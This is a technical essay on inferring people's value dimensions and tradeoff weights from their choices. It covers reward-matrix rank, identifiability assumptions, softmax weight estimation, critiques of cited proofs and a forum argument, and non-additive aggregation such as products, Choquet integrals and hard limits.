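One dimension is always enough to describe one person's total reward, because the total itself can serve as that dimension. Several people's rewards can show that one dimension is too few. Suppose a table of rewards has a row for each person and a column for each outcome. The rank of the table is the smallest number of dimensions whose weighted sums can reproduce every row. The two drivers' rows are (−5.6, −5.4) and (−5.8, −4.5). Neither is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2. A third driver with weights (1, 1) would not raise the rank, however many routes we added, because this driver's total is always a third of the sum of the other two drivers' totals.

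The rank can be lower than the number of values people hold. Suppose all drivers also care about safety (z), and each gives it half the weight of efficiency. Every reward is then a weighted sum of x + z/2 and y, so the rank is still 2, and efficiency and safety behave as one value. We could separate them only if some driver weighted them in a different ratio. If everyone had the same weights, the rank would be 1, however many values people recognised. The rank is also lower if two dimensions always rise and fall together in the available outcomes.

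Data from one person can replace data from several people if that person's weights change over time. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts the reward at each time step in its own column and looks for a table of low rank, without fixing the number of features in advance. The method minimises the sum of the table's singular values, which measure how much the table varies in each independent direction, because minimising the rank directly is hard.

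Rewards estimated from real data contain errors, so their table rarely has an exact low rank. Eldagla and colleagues use a graded measure called effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values after dividing them by their sum. The two drivers' weights, (2, 1) and (1, 2), have singular values of 3 and 1 and an effective rank of about 1.75. Measuring efficiency in minutes instead of hours lowers the effective rank to about 1.06, although the exact rank is still 2. A low effective rank can therefore reflect the choice of units.

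Once the shared dimensions are learned, a new person needs only a new set of weights. *LoRe* (2025) and *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) both use this to model a new user from a few examples. Barreto and colleagues also prove a bound on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error across the whole population. With a fixed number of raters, the bound stays above zero however many comparisons each rater makes, but it shrinks to zero as the number of raters grows. For a fixed total of comparisons, the bound is smallest when each comparison comes from a new rater, though a single comparison reveals very little about that rater's weights. The bound also concerns predictions, which are the same for every M, so even unlimited raters would not make the individual dimensions identifiable.

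Disagreement between raters can still separate groups of dimensions. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) considers raters whose rewards depend on all the relevant factors and some irrelevant ones, perhaps including an answer's length. If no irrelevant factor affects every rater, the relevant factors can be identified as a group, though any invertible transformation of them fits equally well.

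### Assumptions that pick out the dimensions

The most direct remedy is to name the dimensions in advance and collect separate data on each, for instance by asking people which of two trips is more efficient. The weights are then unique if each dimension is scored correctly and no dimension's score is a weighted sum of the others.

Eldagla and colleagues found that collecting separate data for each named value can produce nearly the same dimension for two values, or different dimensions for the same value. For each of eleven concepts, they had a language model write pairs of answers that differed only in that concept, and took the average difference between the answers' numerical representations as the concept's direction. The eleven directions had an effective rank, roughly the number of independent dimensions, of 3.48. The directions for "safety" and "values" had a cosine of 0.98, where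 1 means identical. When a different language model wrote the text for six of the concepts from the same prompts, the average cosine between the old and new directions was 0.67, and the cosine for "repetition" was −0.25. Random error does not explain this mismatch, because directions from two halves of one model's text had an average cosine of about 0.95.

Units are also a problem because some earlier methods require knowing even the correct scales of the features, as Neu and Szepesvári (2012) point out in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*.

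Another common assumption is that nobody puts a negative weight on any dimension. It rules out the mixtures x + y and x − y, because the second driver's weight on x − y is −0.5. But it allows the dimensions 2x + y and x + 2y, which give the drivers weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1). Any two people's totals can serve as the dimensions in this way.

We can require the scores to be non-negative too, for instance by counting the hours and fuel that each trip saves. This turns the task into non-negative matrix factorisation, whose solution is sometimes unique up to the order and units of the dimensions. *Identifiability of Nonnegative Tensor Decompositions via Positive Scattering* (2026) gives a sufficient condition that an observer can check in the reward table itself. In the driving example, the condition holds if one driver cares only about time and another only about fuel, and if one trip saves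 only time and another only fuel. Each driver's reward for the trip that saves only time is then proportional to their weight on time, and the rewards of the driver who cares only about time are proportional to the time each trip saves.

*Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) notes that most data sets do not meet this condition. *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) discusses a weaker one, under which the weights and the scores only have to be sufficiently scattered. With three values, six people would make the weights scattered enough if each ignored one value and weighted one of the other two three times as much as the other, with a different combination for each person. With two values, the weaker condition still requires some people who care only about the first and others who care only about the second. *Bounded Simplex-Structured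 Matrix Factorization* (2022) considers it unlikely that both the weights and the scores are scattered enough in practice, and gives recommender systems as an example.

A model that allows only non-negative weights may also need more dimensions, since it must use two opposite dimensions where a model with weights of either sign can use one. Eldagla and colleagues created 60 artificial raters, some of whom liked what others disliked. With one dimension, the *LoRe* method, which requires non-negative weights, predicted the raters' choices 51 per cent of the time, no better than chance. It reached 89 per cent with a second dimension, as did a model with one dimension and weights of either sign.

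In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire treat non-negative weights as prior knowledge about which features are good and which are bad. With this knowledge, their algorithm can outperform the expert, because a policy that scores higher on every feature is better whatever the sizes of the weights. If the assumed sign of a feature is wrong, the same reasoning can make the policy worse.

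Sparsity is the assumption that each person cares about only a few of the dimensions. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2022) studies this assumption for prediction tasks that share a set of features, where each task corresponds to a person. It shows that without sparsity, the best-fitting model makes the same predictions from mixed features as from the true ones. It then requires the model to fit perfectly while using no more features for each task than the task depends on. Mixed features usually violate this requirement because mixing spreads a task's weights over more features, and the paper proves that the true features are identifiable up to order and scale. The proof assumes infinitely many tasks and does not cover a population with only a finite number of weight patterns. The observer also has to know how many features each task depends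 on, or at least the average.

When there are few people, the sparsest description of their values can use the wrong dimensions. If both drivers really care about time (x) and fuel (y), the sparsest description gives each driver a single value of their own, 2x + y for one and x + 2y for the other. It would use x and y as the dimensions only if enough other drivers cared about just one of them.

### Weights on known dimensions

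Now suppose x and y are the right dimensions and the driver never makes mistakes. Let the weights sum to 1, and let p be efficiency's share. If we ignore exact ties, choosing the highway means 0.8(1 − p) > 0.3p, so p is less than 8/11, or about 0.73. The driver's actual p is 2/3, but watching the same choice a thousand times would not narrow the range.

A choice with the opposite tradeoff gives a lower limit on p. Suppose on another journey a toll road scores 0.5 higher than a back road on efficiency and 0.6 lower on sustainability, and the driver takes the toll road. Then 0.5p > 0.6(1 − p), so p is more than 6/11, or about 0.55. A further choice narrows the remaining range only if the value of p at which the driver would be indifferent lies inside it. If each choice halves the range, ten choices reduce it to about a thousandth of its original width.

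A driver who makes mistakes reveals more, because the error rate depends on how much better one route is. Under softmax choice, the logarithm of the odds of taking the highway is β times the difference between the two totals. Let a and b be the weights on efficiency and sustainability after multiplying each by β. If the driver takes the highway 55 per cent of the time, the log odds are 0.2, so

−0.3a + 0.8b = 0.2.

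An observer who knew that β was 3 for weights that sum to 1 could work out from the frequency that p is 2/3. But if β is unknown, a driver who cares only about fuel and has a β of 0.25 fits equally well. Every value of p below 8/11 fits with some value of β, so the frequency narrows the range no further than the error-free choice did.

The toll road can resolve this. If the driver takes it 60 per cent of the time, the log odds are about 0.4, so 0.5a − 0.6b = 0.4. Only a = 2 and b = 1 satisfy both equations, so the driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability. The new contrast has to be independent of the old one. A journey twice as long on the same kinds of road would add no information, because it would give −0.6a + 1.6b = 0.4, which is the first equation doubled. With d value dimensions and an unknown β, the observer needs d independent contrasts.

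Estimating the weights can take a lot of data even when the contrasts are independent. If the observer sees 100 trips on each journey, the standard errors are about 0.9 for a and 0.5 for b, and making them ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many trips. The errors are larger if the contrasts are nearly multiples of each other, as can happen in a road network where the values are correlated. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) addresses the need for data by choosing the questions that are most informative about the weights.

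The calculation also assumes the driver is equally consistent on both journeys. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) lets the noise vary between options and shows that comparisons alone cannot determine the joint scale of the rewards and the noise. To fix the scale, it adds data on whether each option clears two fixed thresholds. Suppose the noise is normally distributed, and an option clears the lower threshold 84 per cent of the time and the higher one half the time. Its average reward then equals the higher threshold, and its standard deviation equals the gap between the two. The method depends on people keeping the thresholds in the same place.

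### A theorem about noisy comparisons

Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, set out to infer vector-valued rewards from comparisons of trajectories, but their algorithm estimates only the weights. It takes the reward vector for every state and action as an input, computes how the two trajectories in each pair differ on each dimension, and estimates the weights by fitting the softmax model to the comparisons. The matrix ambiguity makes it impossible to infer the reward vectors themselves from the comparisons without further assumptions.

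Cherukuri and Lala assume that people combine the dimensions in a weighted sum, that the noise in their choices follows the softmax model, and that the differences between trajectories are bounded and span all d dimensions, which requires d independent contrasts. They prove that, up to a constant factor, d log(1/δ)/ε² comparisons are enough to keep the error in the weights within a constant times ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

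The proof supports a weaker result. It shows that a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε′² keeps the error in the model's average loss below ε′, and that the error in the weights is then at most proportional to the square root of ε′. To bring the weight error down to ε, ε′ has to be about ε², so the number of comparisons grows as 1/ε⁴. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, this is 100 times as many as the stated rate of 1/ε² gives. The stated rate may still be correct, since errors in this kind of regression normally shrink with the square root of the sample size, as in the driving example, but it needs a different proof. The proof also requires the loss to rise at least quadratically as the weights move away from their true values, and the loss rises very slowly in some directions if the contrasts are nearly dependent.

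Cherukuri and Lala also want to recover a whole range of acceptable weights, which they call a cone. Their proof covers the range with about (1/ε)^(d−1) separate estimates, which is a billion for ten dimensions at ε = 0.1. The stated number of comparisons does not grow with this number, and they do not explain how to divide the data so that different estimates approach different parts of the range. The guarantee also requires only that every estimated set of weights be close to some true one, so a single correct estimate would satisfy it even if the rest of the range were missed.

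They also argue that every method needs at least about d/ε² comparisons. The proof compares an agent with weights (1, 0, …, 0) and one with weights (cos ε, sin ε, 0, …, 0), but then treats the second weight as zero for both agents. Restoring the missing sin ε gives a bound of that form, but only for comparisons drawn at random and for d well below 1/ε².

In a simulated test, a thermostat traded energy efficiency against comfort, with true weights of 0.3 on efficiency and 0.7 on comfort. The average estimates were 0.232 and 0.768. This makes the estimated weight on comfort 3.3 times the weight on efficiency, when the true ratio is 2.3, though Cherukuri and Lala describe the result as high fidelity. In a separate comparison, the average total error in the weights was 0.139 for ordinary logistic regression and 0.136 for the full method.

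### Do learnable values have to be low-dimensional?

The forum post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that AI systems can learn human values only because evolution compressed human motivation into a small number of channels. The argument relies on a formula from Abbeel and Ng for the number of expert trajectories, m, that their algorithm needs:

m ≥ (2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) × ln(2k/δ).

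Here k is the number of features, ε is the allowed shortfall in the discounted total reward, and δ is the probability of failure. With ε = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 120 million trajectories for 10 features and 21 billion for 1,000. The post concludes that learning would be hopeless if values were complex, but might be possible if about 200 times fewer trajectories were needed.

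The arithmetic is roughly right, but the conclusion does not follow, because Abbeel and Ng prove only that this many trajectories are enough, and fewer might also work. They tested the algorithm on a simulated grid with 64 features, for which the formula gives about a billion trajectories at the same settings, and a few trajectories were enough to bring its performance close to the expert's. The algorithm did learn from fewer trajectories when told which features had non-zero weights, which fits the post's broader idea that fewer dimensions are easier to learn.

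The post also wrongly treats ε = 0.1 as a 10 per cent tolerance. In Abbeel and Ng's set-up, the reward at each step is at most 1, so with γ = 0.99 the discounted total is at most 100, and an ε of 0.1 is 0.1 per cent of that maximum. A 10 per cent tolerance is ε = 10, which reduces the figures to about 12,000 trajectories for 10 features and 2.1 million for 1,000.

Even the steep growth with k may come from the proof rather than the problem itself. Syed and Schapire prove a similar guarantee in which the number of trajectories grows only with the logarithm of k. Because the weights sum to 1, the error in the total can't exceed the largest error on any single feature, however many features there are. If sampling is the only source of error, their bound at the post's settings is about 110 million trajectories for 10 features and 190 million for 1,000. They believe the same analysis applies to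 Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

More importantly, the formula guarantees good performance but does not guarantee the recovery of values, although the weights Abbeel and Ng found generally made intuitive sense. When the demonstrator tried to hit other cars, for example, the weight on collisions was positive. Sometimes no amount of data is enough to recover the weights, as with the error-free driver who always takes the highway. The formula also takes the features as given, whereas someone learning human values would have to discover them too.

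Commenters on the post object that values with few dimensions can still be complex. A language model may represent "elephant" as a single direction, but sending an alien one number would not explain elephants. In the terms used here, the weights may be few while the groundings are very complex. Another commenter argues that simple reward signals in the brain could still produce complicated values, because people also learn from complicated experience.

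A weaker version of the post's argument holds. If the noise level is unknown, each extra dimension requires another independent contrast, unless the observer assumes that most weights are zero. A thousand dimensions would need at least a thousand contrasts, and many more observations to measure each contrast accurately, but this does not imply that billions are needed.

The post proposes to test whether values are low-dimensional by asking people to compare pairs of options that bear on their values. If there are about ten dimensions, predictions of their answers should stop improving much after roughly 150 comparisons. At best, this plateau would show the number of independent dimensions in people's answers to those particular questions. Values that everyone holds in the same proportion to each other would count as one dimension, and a value on which the options never differed would not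 be detected.

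## Telling interacting values from independent ones

An observer who knows an agent's value dimensions can estimate its tradeoff weights from a few well-chosen contrasts, but only if the values combine in a weighted sum. In the roadworks example, one model of the driver was 2x + y − xy, where x is efficiency and y is sustainability. The last term penalises trips that are both slow and wasteful, so the two values seem to interact.

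However, 2x + y − xy equals 2 − (1 − x)(2 − y). Both scores are negative, so both brackets are positive, and the driver takes the route with the smallest product, which also has the smallest log(1 − x) + log(2 − y). A second driver who minimises the sum of a time penalty, log(1 − x), and a fuel penalty, log(2 − y), would therefore make the same choice as the first on every journey. Under this description the values don't interact, though each extra minute matters less the longer the trip already is.

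### Conditions for independence

An aggregation function is additive if it is a sum of separate functions of each score, such as u(x) + v(y). A weighted sum of the scores is the special case in which u and v are straight lines. A multiplicative function also has a product term, as in au(x) + bv(y) + cu(x)v(y). If c is positive, a high score on one dimension makes the other worth more, and if c is negative, it makes the other worth less. Models of moral dilemmas also use product terms of this kind. With more dimensions, the multiplicative form is

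1 + KU = (1 + Kk₁u₁)(1 + Kk₂u₂)(1 + Kk₃u₃)…,

where U is the overall score, each k is a tradeoff weight, and the single number K sets the strength of every interaction.

Keeney and Raiffa set out the standard conditions for these forms in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), a founding text of multi-attribute utility theory. Under mild technical assumptions, each condition in the table implies the form next to it.

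| Condition | What it requires | Form it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Preferential independence | How the agent trades some dimensions against each other does not depend on the levels of the rest | Additive for choices between certain outcomes, given three or more dimensions |
| Utility independence | How the agent ranks gambles on some dimensions does not depend on the levels of the rest | Additive or multiplicative |
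| Additive independence | How the agent ranks gambles depends only on the chances of each score on each dimension taken separately | Additive, for gambles too |

Choices that involve no risk can violate preferential independence, the condition that the tradeoff between two dimensions doesn't depend on the level of a third. An agent that maximises xy + z would give up y units of z for one more unit of x. Its tradeoff between x and z therefore depends on y, so no additive function fits its choices. This test needs a third dimension to vary. With only two, an additive function often fits even when a product seems more natural.

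### What gambles add

Suppose the scores x and y are both positive. If every outcome is certain, an agent that maximises xy makes the same choices as one that maximises log x + log y, because log x + log y equals log(xy), which rises whenever xy does. The two agents' choices between gambles can differ if each maximises the average of its function over the possible outcomes.

| Function | Sure (4, 4) | Even gamble on (1, 1) or (9, 9) | Even gamble on (1, 9) or (9, 1) |
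|---|---|---|---|
| xy | 16 | 41 | 9 |
| log x + log y | 2.77 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| x² + y² | 32 | 82 | 82 |

The product agent chooses an even gamble between (1, 1) and (9, 9) over a sure (4, 4), while the logarithm agent takes the sure option. Gambling does not prove that the values interact, though, since an agent that maximises the additive function x² + y² also gambles. A better test is to offer a choice between that gamble and an even gamble between (1, 9) and (9, 1). In both, x is equally likely to be 1 or 9, and so is y. Every additive agent is therefore indifferent between them, but the product agent strongly prefers the gamble in which the high scores come together.

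Even this preference has two descriptions. Since xy equals exp(log x + log y), we can also describe the product agent as adding two independent values, log x and log y, and liking to take risks with the total. Both descriptions give the same function, so we could never tell them apart from the agent's choices.

Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, similarly separate an agent's attitude to risk from its reward. Their agent maximises the average of U(total reward), where U is an increasing function. A linear U makes the agent neutral about risk, while a U that flattens as total reward grows makes it cautious. They prove that if the environment involves no chance, U has no effect on which policies are optimal, so an observer can learn nothing about its curvature there.

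An agent's mistakes could in principle be used instead of gambles to tell whether it multiplies values or adds their logarithms. Under softmax choice, an agent that adds logarithms chooses (4, 4) over (3, 4) exactly as often as it chooses (8, 8) over (6, 8), because the totals differ by log(4/3) in both cases. For an agent that multiplies, the differences are 4 and 16, so with a β of 0.1 it chooses the better option 60 and 83 per cent of the time. But an agent that adds logarithms and is more attentive when more is at stake could produce the same percentages, so the test depends on an accurate model of the noise.

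### Why linear weights fit any single environment

The gamble test assumes that the agent evaluates each outcome separately, but some agents care about averages. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a company that processes large numbers of videos every day and cares about its average power use and average delay. The company applies its aggregation function to these averages, and its behaviour in a single environment always fits some set of linear weights.

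This follows from the shape of the set of averages the agent can attain. If the agent tosses a coin before each run to choose between any two policies, its averages lie halfway between theirs. Other odds give the other points on the straight line between them, so the attainable set contains the whole line between any two of its points, which means it is convex. If the agent's choice is undominated, we can therefore draw a straight line through the chosen point that separates the attainable points from those that are better on both dimensions. The slope of this line gives weights under which no attainable point has a higher total than the chosen one.

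In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) consider runs of fixed length that always begin in the same state, with finitely many states and actions. They prove that if the agent may randomise, the attainable set is a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners, and a policy is undominated exactly when it is optimal for some strictly positive weights. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that if an agent minimises any function that rises with each of its K long-run average costs, its best policy is undominated and is a mixture of at most K undominated policies that do not randomise. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) notes that once we have the policies that are optimal for linear weights, we can mix them to build an optimal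 policy for any increasing function.

Weights can fit an agent's behaviour without predicting it. Qiu and colleagues consider a choice between one action that scores (0.2, 0.8) and another that scores (0.8, 0.2). An agent that maximises the product of its average scores takes each action half the time. Equal weights fit this behaviour, but they fit every other mixture equally well, because the two average scores always sum to 1. If the second action improves to (0.8, 0.3), an agent with equal weights always takes it, while the product-maximising agent takes it about 63 per cent of the time.

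Wang, Sun and Zheng (2019), in *Beyond Winning and Losing*, infer linear weights on video-game players' motives from their behaviour. They assume that no alternative beats a player's behaviour on every dimension, and they present this as weaker than the usual assumption that the player maximises a single reward. For whole policies, however, a theorem they use implies that their assumption holds exactly when the behaviour maximises some weighted sum of the dimensions with non-negative weights. The weights they recover could therefore fit just as well if the players combined their motives by some other increasing function.

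The argument fails if the agent cannot mix its options. Suppose it must choose once between (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9). If the weights sum to 1, (4, 4) always totals 4 and at least one of the lopsided options totals 5 or more, so no weighted sum picks (4, 4). An agent that maximises xy picks it, since 16 is more than 9. Benabbou, Leroy and Lust (2023), in *RIGA*, use a similar example to argue for functions that can favour balanced compromises. Choosing (4, 4) once rules out a weighted sum of x and y, but it does not show that the values interact, because an agent that maximises log x + log y also picks (4, 4).

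### Changing what the agent can attain

Suppose an agent can attain any non-negative averages x and y with x² + y² ≤ 50. If it maximises xy, it picks (5, 5), and so does an agent that maximises x + y. Weights of 1:1 therefore fit the product agent perfectly in this environment. A second environment can rule out linear weights, even for an agent that cares about averages.

Now suppose x becomes easier to obtain, and the limit changes to x²/4 + y² ≤ 50. The product agent picks (10, 5). An agent with weights of 1:1 picks about (12.6, 3.2), which totals 15.8, compared with 15 for (10, 5). Only weights of 1:2 fit the product agent's new choice.

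The weights appear to change because an extra unit of x adds y to the product, and an extra unit of y adds x. Near any point (x, y), the product agent therefore behaves as if its weights were y:x, which is 5:5 in the first environment and 5:10 in the second. An observer who assumed linear weights would conclude that the agent had started to care twice as much about y. Weights can change over time, but the observer could test for this by returning the agent to the first environment. The product agent would pick (5, 5) again, while an agent whose weights had changed to 1:2 would pick about (3.2, 6.3).

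If an agent applies its value function to its averages, no further environment can separate the product xy from the sum log x + log y, because both functions rank every pair of averages the same way. Gambles cannot separate them either. An even gamble between (1, 1) and (9, 9) averages (5, 5), so an agent with either function chooses it over (4, 4).

### Average outcomes and single runs

To know which tests will work, the observer has to find out whether the agent cares about its average outcome or the outcome of each run. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with commuters. A taxi costs 20 and takes 10 minutes, while a train costs 5 and takes 30 minutes. Suppose the train always makes the commuter late. A commuter who wants to be on time on at least 75 per cent of days can take the taxi on those days and the train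 on the rest, paying 16.25 on average. One who must never be late has to take the taxi every day and pay 20.

The earlier choice between a sure (1, 1) and an even gamble on (3, 0) or (0, 3) also separates the two kinds of agent, because a product agent takes the gamble only if it cares about the average on each dimension.

If the agent cares about each run's totals, its choices can depend on what it has already gained. Suppose an agent that maximises the product of x and y has one decision left, between adding 3 to x and adding 3 to y. If its totals so far are (6, 1), adding to y gives a product of 24 and adding to x gives 9, so it adds to y. If its totals are (1, 6), it adds to x for the same reason. Past gains never affect the choices of an agent that maximises a weighted sum, because they add the same amount to the value of both options.

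In an example from Lazzati and Metelli, people choose between a safe €50 and a risky option that pays either €150 or nothing. Most would be more willing to take the risk if they had already earned €1,000. If the two risky outcomes are equally likely and U is the square root of total earnings, a person who has earned nothing takes the safe option, which has an expected U of 7.07, compared with 6.12 for the risky one. After earning €1,000, the same person takes the risky option, which has an expected U of 32.77, compared with 32.40 for the safe one.

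An observer who ignores past gains can easily misread such an agent. If the product agent reaches its last decision equally often with (6, 1) and (1, 6), it adds to x and to y equally often. A softmax model that records only the present state would represent the agent as indifferent, although the agent has a strong preference each time. The usual solution is to include the running totals in the state. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) point out in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* that some learning algorithms may need the same change, because they assume that future rewards add to past ones.

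An agent that cares about averages does not need this memory. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) notes that randomised policies that depend only on the present state can attain every combination of average totals that policies with memory can.

Mertens and colleagues trained artificial agents on a version of their toxic-exposure example in which harm to a worker rises steeply around a monthly dose of 400 units. An agent trained on the outcome of each month rotated the three workers and kept each near 400. An agent trained on average doses kept two workers below 400 and let the least experienced one exceed it. The two agents also used different learning algorithms, so the difference in their behaviour may not come entirely from training on monthly outcomes rather than averages.

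### The Choquet integral

A product is only one way for values to interact. The Choquet integral gives a weight to every set of dimensions, not just to each dimension. *Stochastic Multiobjective Acceptability Analysis for the Choquet integral preference model* (Angilella, Corrente and Greco, 2018) defines it by sorting an option's scores from lowest to highest. The lowest score counts in full because every dimension reaches it. Each increase from one score to the next is multiplied by the weight of the set of dimensions that reach the higher score.

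Suppose x alone has a weight of 0.3, y alone has 0.3, and the two together have 1. The option (9, 1) then scores 1 × 1 + 8 × 0.3, or 3.4, while (4, 4) scores 4. With two dimensions we can write this function as

0.3x + 0.3y + 0.4 min(x, y),

where min(x, y) is the lower of the two scores. The last term rewards balance. With more dimensions, the pairwise version has one term for each dimension and one min term for each pair. A positive coefficient on a pair means that the two values complement each other, and a negative one means that they overlap. In an example from Angilella and colleagues, a buyer of sports cars gives top speed and acceleration less weight together than the sum of their separate weights, because fast cars usually accelerate well too. A high speed and a low price are worth more together, because the combination is rare.

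When x is greater than y, the lower score is y, and the function becomes 0.3x + 0.7y. When y is greater than x, the weights swap, so the function treats the two values identically. An observer who sees only options with x greater than y would find that weights of 0.3 and 0.7 fit perfectly, and would wrongly conclude that the agent cares more than twice as much about y as about x.

Unlike the product, this interaction can show up in choices between outcomes that are certain, such as how much y the agent would give up for a small gain in x.

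| | y = 2 | y = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 2.33 per unit of x | 2.33 per unit of x |
| x = 3 | 0.43 per unit of x | 2.33 per unit of x |

In an additive model, moving from y = 2 to y = 4 multiplies this rate by the same factor whatever x is. Here the same move leaves the rate unchanged when x is 1 but multiplies it by more than five when x is 3, so no additive function fits. The observer needs options on both sides of the line x = y to detect this.

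With n dimensions, the full Choquet integral has 2ⁿ − 2 free weights, which is 1,022 for ten dimensions. The pairwise version has n + n(n − 1)/2 coefficients that must sum to 1, which leaves 54 free for ten dimensions. If the scores are already on a common scale, the function is linear in these coefficients, so every choice gives a linear inequality, as with ordinary weights. Benabbou and colleagues use this to choose informative questions for a person whose coefficients are unknown. On route-planning problems with 300 cities and seven objectives, their method needed at most 25 questions, because finding a good route does not require an exact value for every coefficient.

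Pairwise interaction terms may also not be enough. *Robust Ordinal Regression for Subsets Comparisons with Interactions* (Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues, 2023) studies preferences between sets of items, such as combinations of frozen-yogurt flavours. In one example, four items are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, but any set that contains the first three loses 10. Any two of those three are worth more together than either is alone, yet all three together are worth less than nothing. A pairwise model cannot reproduce this ranking, because it would value the three together at the sum of the three pairs minus the sum of the three single items, which is positive. A model that adds a term for just that set of three needs five coefficients, while one that adds terms for every pair and every set of three needs 14.

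Gilbert and colleagues also show that a ranking of single items doesn't always settle how sets of those items compare. Values of 1, 2, 3 and 5 rank four items in the same order as values of 1, 3, 4 and 5. With the first values, the lowest and highest items together are worth more than the middle two (6 against 5), but with the second they are worth less (6 against 7). Their method searches for the simplest models that fit the known preferences and makes a prediction only when all of those models give the same answer.

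### Putting different values on one scale

The term min(x, y) makes sense only if the two scores are comparable. Angilella and colleagues ask, for example, whether a top speed of 200 km/h is as valuable as a price of €35,000. They consider many common scales and sets of coefficients that fit a person's stated preferences, and report how often each option comes first. An option that wins under nearly all of them is a safe recommendation even though the scale is unknown.

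*Choquet integral in decision analysis* (Timonin, 2018) criticises researchers who simply assume a common scale for different features. One such study used the Choquet integral to find out which hotel features matter to different groups of TripAdvisor reviewers. It treated four stars for location as equal to four stars for cleanliness, and a step from one star to two as equal to a step from four to five. If reviewers use the stars differently for each feature, the estimated importance of the features and their interactions could be wrong.

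Alternatively, we can infer the scales together with the coefficients, but this is much harder to compute and works only if the values interact enough. In an additive model we can rescale each dimension separately, as when hours became minutes, but we can't do this when the values interact. Suppose an agent's willingness to trade time for fuel changes abruptly when a trip saves one hour and two litres. In the Choquet model, this means one hour and two litres are at the same level on the common scale.

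Timonin shows that if the dimensions fall into groups that interact only within themselves, we can compare the importance of dimensions only within each group. The absence of interaction between groups is still a meaningful finding, because it holds under every scale that fits.

### Strict priorities and hard limits

Some people say that no gain in speed could justify a loss of safety. An agent with this strict priority compares options on speed only if they are equally safe. If options differ in safety by at least 0.01 and in speed by at most 10, any weight on safety above 1,000 times the weight on speed produces the same choices as the strict priority. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, a large enough weight always reproduces a strict priority.

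On a smooth frontier, no finite weight exactly reproduces strict priority, but the difference can be tiny. With x² + y² ≤ 50, an agent that gives strict priority to x picks (7.07, 0), while one with weights of 100:1 picks about (7.07, 0.07). To tell them apart, an observer could offer ever larger gains in y for ever smaller losses in x. If the agent accepts any offer, its priority is not strict, but if it refuses, the observer learns only that the weight on x is above a certain level.

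A hard limit is different because it has no effect until the agent reaches it. Suppose an agent maximises x + y but never lets y fall below 4. The table compares it with the agents from earlier examples, all of which apply their functions to averages.

| What the agent maximises | Choice when x² + y² ≤ 50 | Choice when x²/4 + y² ≤ 50 |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | (5, 5) | (12.6, 3.2) |
| x + y, with y at least 4 | (5, 5) | (11.7, 4) |
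| xy | (5, 5) | (10, 5) |
| 0.3x + 0.3y + 0.4 min(x, y) | (5, 5) | (9.2, 5.4) |

All four agents behave the same way in the first environment. In the second, their choices differ, but the last two agents' choices are close enough that an observer would need accurate estimates to tell them apart. Linear weights of about 0.73:1 would also explain the choice of the agent with the limit in the second environment. A third environment, in which y is easier to obtain than x, reveals more about the limit. If x² + y²/4 ≤ 50, the agent with the limit picks (3.2, 12.6), as it would without a limit, whereas the product agent picks (5, 10).

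Large penalties can look like hard limits too. Vamplew and colleagues describe a mining company that could put most of its workforce into a risky exploration but might then fail to deliver on its contracts. Treating the contracts as a hard limit would rule out the exploration, whatever the possible gain. Treating a breach as a penalty would allow the exploration if the gain were large enough, but the penalty has to include the damage to the company's reputation, which is hard to estimate. They suggest computing the best plan for each of many estimates of the damage and letting the managers choose among the plans. If the managers keep the contracts when breaking them would bring in an extra €2 million, an observer learns that they put the total cost of a breach at €2 million or more, but not whether any larger sum would change their minds.

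The Choquet integral allows a milder kind of limit, which Timonin calls a veto. Every set of dimensions that leaves out the veto dimension has a weight of zero, so an option's overall score cannot exceed its score on that dimension. If safety were a veto, a very unsafe car would score badly however fast it was, but the agent might still choose it if every alternative was worse. Researchers have also tried to infer hard limits from simulated behaviour.

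### Inferring a curved utility

Lazzati and Metelli turn their model of risk into an inverse method, which assumes that the observer knows the reward and infers U, the function the agent applies to its total reward. Inferring both at once would be more useful but is harder. Even when the reward is known and observation is unlimited, many functions usually fit the agent's behaviour in a single environment. In the money example, a person with no earnings who takes the safe €50 shows only that U(50) is at least halfway between U(0) and U(150). Functions that fit the observed behaviour can predict different choices once the rewards or transition probabilities change. Observing the agent in several environments reduces this ambiguity, because each adds inequalities that the same U must satisfy.

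Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek (2024), in *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory*, consider agents whose utility is a concave function of how often they visit each state and take each action. A function is concave if its value at a mixture of two points is never below the same mixture of its values at those points. This covers many agents that care about averages, including those with hard limits on those averages, and people who find it hard to depart from their habits.

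In one example, a ship's captain receives a reward of 10 for reaching port A, 5 for port B or 1 for port C, and −100 for entering dangerous waters. The best route leads to A but leaves no room for error. The captain is tired and likely to make mistakes, so takes a course to B that leaves more room for error. An observer who assumes perfectly optimal behaviour would reject the captain's true reward function, because under it the only optimal route leads to A. More data would not help, because the observer has already ruled out the true reward function.

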